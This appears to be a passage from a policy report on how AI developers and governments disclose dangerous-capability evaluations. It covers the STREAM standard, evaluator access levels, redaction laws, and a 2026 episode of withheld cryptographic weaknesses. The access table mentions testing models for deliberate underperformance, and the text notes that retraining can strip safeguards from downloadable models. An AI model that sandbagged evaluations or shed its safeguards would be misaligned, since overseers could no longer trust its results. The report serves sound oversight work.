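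Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made the first complaint about the nuclear classifier in *Wired* in October 2025, calling the project security theatre. Khlaaf argued that if Claude had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result would reflect that missing data rather than the thoroughness of the NNSA's questions. This is a fair point about what the probing could prove, but it does not make the filter useless, because a capable designer can make substantial progress with public sources, as the Nth Country Experiment showed.

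Developers can also reply that precautions are a burden to them. METR notes that filters of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to build, and that they sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, which annoys paying customers. A company that accepts these drawbacks is probably doing more than advertising, but it may still be wrong about the risk. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra biological safeguards, was one of the models that gave novices no significant advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial. But Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out a serious risk, and the trial does not rule one out either, because its results are compatible with a 2.6-fold uplift.

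Readers can detect understated risk more easily when a developer discloses how it ran its tests. Meta concluded that its coding model was safe to release for anyone to download, but disclosed that it had not tried retraining the model to remove its safeguards or strengthen harmful abilities. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it this way, so the test may have underestimated the danger. Meta also based its conclusion on a comparison with models already available, finding that its own added no risk beyond theirs. One of those models had scored nearly twice as high as human experts on the virology test. A developer using this standard will always pass a model that matches the most dangerous one already available.

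## How AI evaluations are reported and checked when details stay private

Developers decide for themselves how much to disclose, as Meta did with its coding model, so their safety reports are hard to compare. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They had found that companies often left out basic facts about their methods and sometimes altered published tests without fully explaining the changes.

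### What a report should disclose

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The team consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report should say |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that it has or lacks a dangerous ability; a sample question |
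| Test and marking | How many questions there were, who wrote the marking scheme, how far the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, how they drew out its ability |
| Model's results | Average and best scores, number of runs, margin of error |
| Comparison with people | Who took the test, how the testers recruited them, how their conditions differed from the model's |
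| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, who disagreed |

A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so usually no more than 23 apply to a single test. The total can hide a serious gap. A report that met 22 of 23 criteria would score 96 per cent even if it left out whether the safeguards were on, and without that information readers could mistake a model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge.

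McCaslin and colleagues want developers to decide before a test which score would count as reassuring. In one of their sample texts, a score below 60 per cent, the level of undergraduate science students, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Such a rule is reliable only if the test has many questions. A model that can answer 65 per cent of all questions of this kind has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 60 per cent, and so appearing safe, on 48 questions chosen at random. On 480 questions, the chance is about one in a hundred.

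Some of these disclosures could help an attacker, so STREAM lets developers black out most of a sample question. Its example hides the pathogen, the trait to be changed and the laboratory steps, but includes the rough length of the hidden passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty. Readers can judge how demanding the test is without learning a method.

If redaction is not enough, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's attestation. The developer then loses no points for the omission. STREAM requires only that the attestation be relevant to the missing details, so attestations can vary widely in how much they verify. A statement that an institute had received the answer key would provide much less assurance than a statement that its own biologists had marked a sample of the answers.

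Before finishing the STREAM standard, the team tested its clarity by having five people grade two recent company reports to see whether they reached similar scores. The closest thing to an industry survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project that grades companies on a much wider range of disclosures, including their data and computing power. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the project also changed its questions between those years. Full compliance with STREAM would not show that a model was safe, because a company can fully describe a bad test.

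### How much access outside testers get

An outside evaluator can check more than a reader of the report can, but how much more depends on the access the company allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access before a model's release.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they gain |
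|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product, with its filters | Some evidence about the product, too late to affect its release |
| Level 1, "black-box" | Question the unreleased model with its safeguards off and read its written reasoning | They can find obvious dangers and tell a refusal from a lack of ability |
| Level 2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | They can bring out hidden abilities and measure rare behaviour more precisely |
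| Level 3, "white-box" | Also examine and alter its internal calculations, and read the company's full test reports | They can look for deliberate underperformance and check the company's own results |

Seeing a model's word probabilities helps evaluators because dangerous answers may be rare. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can directly calculate how likely that answer is. This works less well for harmful advice that the model could word in thousands of ways.

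Level 2 access would also let evaluators try the retraining that Meta left out of its own tests.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide level 2 access. The case for level 3 depends on studies of openly available models, since outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed one. More access also exposes more secrets. Word probabilities can reveal how a company built its model, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and showing sensitive documents only in a supervised room, much as nuclear inspectors study some designs on a state's premises.

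Time is often the tighter limit on outside testing. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Britain's AI Security Institute and another outside group had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Less than a week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

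Some evaluators also rely on attestations from the company they are checking. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance is useful context, but OpenAI had an interest in the outcome and METR could not see those internal results.

### What the law lets developers leave out

California, New York and the European Union all expect the largest AI developers to publish information about severe risks, but let them withhold some of it. They differ mainly in who sees the full text.

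California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

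New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety plan with only the redactions federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with wording based on California's law, including its approach to redaction. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

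The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each covered model, redacting it only where national security law requires. They publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

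| Rules | What the public sees | Who else sees the full text |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A report with redactions, described where possible | Nobody routinely; the developer stores it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Nobody routinely; the developer stores it |
| EU code of practice | A summary, in some cases | The AI Office, subject to national security law |

The European approach is better for catching a misleading report, because officials can compare the full text with the summary and with other companies' reports. In California, the attorney general can penalise a false statement about catastrophic risk, but first has to suspect one. SB 53 makes that suspicion more likely by protecting employees who report serious dangers. California's rule is better for ordinary readers in one respect, because they can see that something is missing and usually what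 kind of information it is. A European summary may give no sign of what the company left out.

None of these rules gives an international panel a right to the full reports, and EU confidentiality rules would stop the AI Office from simply handing them over. The office could still publish anonymous totals, such as how many reports stated which safeguards were on during testing. These totals would not help an attacker, and they would provide the missing figures on reporting practice.

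### What government institutes publish and share

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under agreements with the companies. In late 2024, under their earlier names, they published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports included scores for biology, hacking and software. The biology scores came from a public set of research questions, so readers could see what the test measured, but the questions did not cover weapons.

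The British institute has published findings from more sensitive tests without revealing which model produced which result. In May 2024 it reported results for five models identified only by colour, and its later report on trends combined results without naming models. Readers can use these reports to follow the general advance in dangerous abilities, but not to check a particular company's claim.

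The institutes withhold their most sensitive questions and the weaknesses they find in filters. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their filters, with details of their design and known vulnerabilities, which would also be useful to an attacker. The institutes also depend on companies for access, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. The American centre was much more forthcoming about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable comparison of DeepSeek's models with named American ones, and it did not need DeepSeek's permission to do so.

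Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In 2025 the network published a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Such exercises help institutes agree on methods, but they don't require a member to share what it learned in confidence about an unreleased model. Sharing that would normally need the company's consent. Governments may instead share the most sensitive findings through intelligence channels, as the United States and Britain did with a discovery in cryptography in late 2026.

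### The cryptography results that Anthropic published

Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency NIST chose two standards based on it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to resist future quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several results about lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found, including a new quantum attack on some kinds of lattice.

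Two weeks before publication, Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose website lists 21 cryptographers serving in a personal capacity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released on the day of publication, concluded that the attack does not currently threaten the standards because it needs far more computation than attacks that are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

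The attack still matters because the number of steps it needs grows far more slowly than exponentially as the lattice's components get larger. For a fixed number of components of size *n*, it rises roughly as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*. Ignoring constants, an attack that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps would go from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which makes the attack less effective. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but does not know whether their improvements will make the standards easier to break.

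Outsiders could check this reasoning quickly. The day after publication, Ryan published a separate analysis for the security company Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), and also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic had released computer-checkable versions of its proofs. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing in July about earlier findings in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), warned that such a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and that experts often have to judge whether the statement means what readers think it does.

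Anthropic also said it had found no better way to attack the mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. Readers could not verify this from the papers, because a failed search leaves no proof. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Without those details, readers could not tell whether a company had found nothing after a month's work by thousands of AI agents or an afternoon's work by one.

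### The weaknesses that two companies withheld

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

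The agencies did not say whether they meant the lattice results. This omission was damaging because hurrying to adopt the lattice standards would be sensible if the weakness was in older systems, but a mistake if someone had broken the standards themselves. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. On the same day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

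Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December. In a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026), they said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

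| What the public wanted to know | Published lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Are the findings correct? | Anyone with the skill can check the proofs | Two companies and two governments say so |
| Which systems do they affect? | Named types of lattice | Some systems now in use, but not the post-quantum standards |
| How close is a practical attack? | Independent experts estimated the cost | Officials say there is no immediate threat |
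| What should users do? | Keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they can support | Move to the new standards faster |
| How hard did the companies look? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The British confirmation adds less than a fully independent check would. Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the public does not know whether British mathematicians repeated the work. Two rival companies each found weaknesses, which is stronger evidence, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones.

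The NSA's record gives reasons both to trust and to doubt the agency. In the 1970s it advised on the design of the DES encryption standard, and outsiders suspected the agency of adding a hidden flaw. Around 1990 academics discovered a method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. One of the designers later confirmed that the design team had known the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. But documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had put a back door into a standard for generating random numbers, which NIST then withdrew.

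The insiders' actions are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Companies rarely speed up expensive work unless they believe the danger is real. Britain has kept its target of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. These decisions are compatible, since two technology companies can replace their software faster than a whole country can, but an outsider cannot use them to work out how much time is left.

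The partial disclosures caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The experts were right about the public evidence, but most people who had seen the non-public evidence could not discuss it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Prince then pointed to anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common older methods. If he was describing the discovery and not just the systems that need replacing anyway, the remark was an attention hazard.

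In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. Members of a group like CIRG could have confirmed publicly that the secret discovery was unrelated to the lattice papers and agreed on how to describe its urgency without naming an algorithm. Their statement would have added little unless they had permission to disagree with the NSA.

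The companies might also have been able to prove their claim without explaining it. Green points out that a complete attack is very easy to check. An outsider could create a new public key and ask the company to produce a signature that only the holder of the matching private key should be able to make. The method would stay secret, but the test would reveal which algorithm was weak. The test would also fail if the attack were still too slow to carry out, which the official assurances may imply.

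Anthropic could publish the lattice attack because nobody can use it, whereas the weaknesses it withheld may become usable before everyone has replaced the old systems. The two cases therefore don't allow a fair comparison of openness and secrecy. Withholding the other weaknesses for a time was probably right, but announcing them was itself an idea hazard, like Google's announcement about its secret quantum circuits.

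Governments may not leave such decisions to companies for much longer. Soghoian's 7 December update cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. If those rules covered publication, they could also hold back papers like the lattice results, which outsiders were able to assess within a day.

### What the international bodies can do with sensitive evidence

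Countries at a summit in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says, so governments have no veto, unlike at the IPCC. Readers cannot see the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies.

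The report reviews existing research and has no system for taking in classified evidence. Its writers use companies' own reports and say where evidence is secret or missing, as they did for biological weapons. This keeps the report checkable, but it can leave the writers dependent on a company's word. In December 2024, after the first edition was written, OpenAI announced striking test scores for its o3 model. Bengio added a note about them before the edition was published the next month, although the public could not yet use the model. The scores were important enough to mention, and the note made clear that the report had not assessed them.

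The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members, who include Bengio, serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American opposition matters because most of the companies that hold the unpublished tests are based in the United States.

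The panel's main output is a yearly report that summarizes existing research, as the International AI Safety Report does. The report is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The assembly scheduled the first one for a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel cannot require companies or states to provide evidence.

The assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters. This probably made it easier for states to agree, and it spares the panel many disputes over classified files. But neither this panel nor the UN's panel on nuclear war covers the use of AI in nuclear command. The first cannot assess it because it is military, and the second studies the effects of nuclear war, not its possible causes.

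The boundary is less clear when civilian companies find something that intelligence agencies then take over. Commercial laboratories found the withheld cryptographic weaknesses, which affect civilian systems, but Whitehouse described their exploitation as "the domain of national security". The UN panel could reasonably treat the weaknesses as a civilian matter, though it would have only the public statements to work from, whereas it could read the proofs for the lattice attack.
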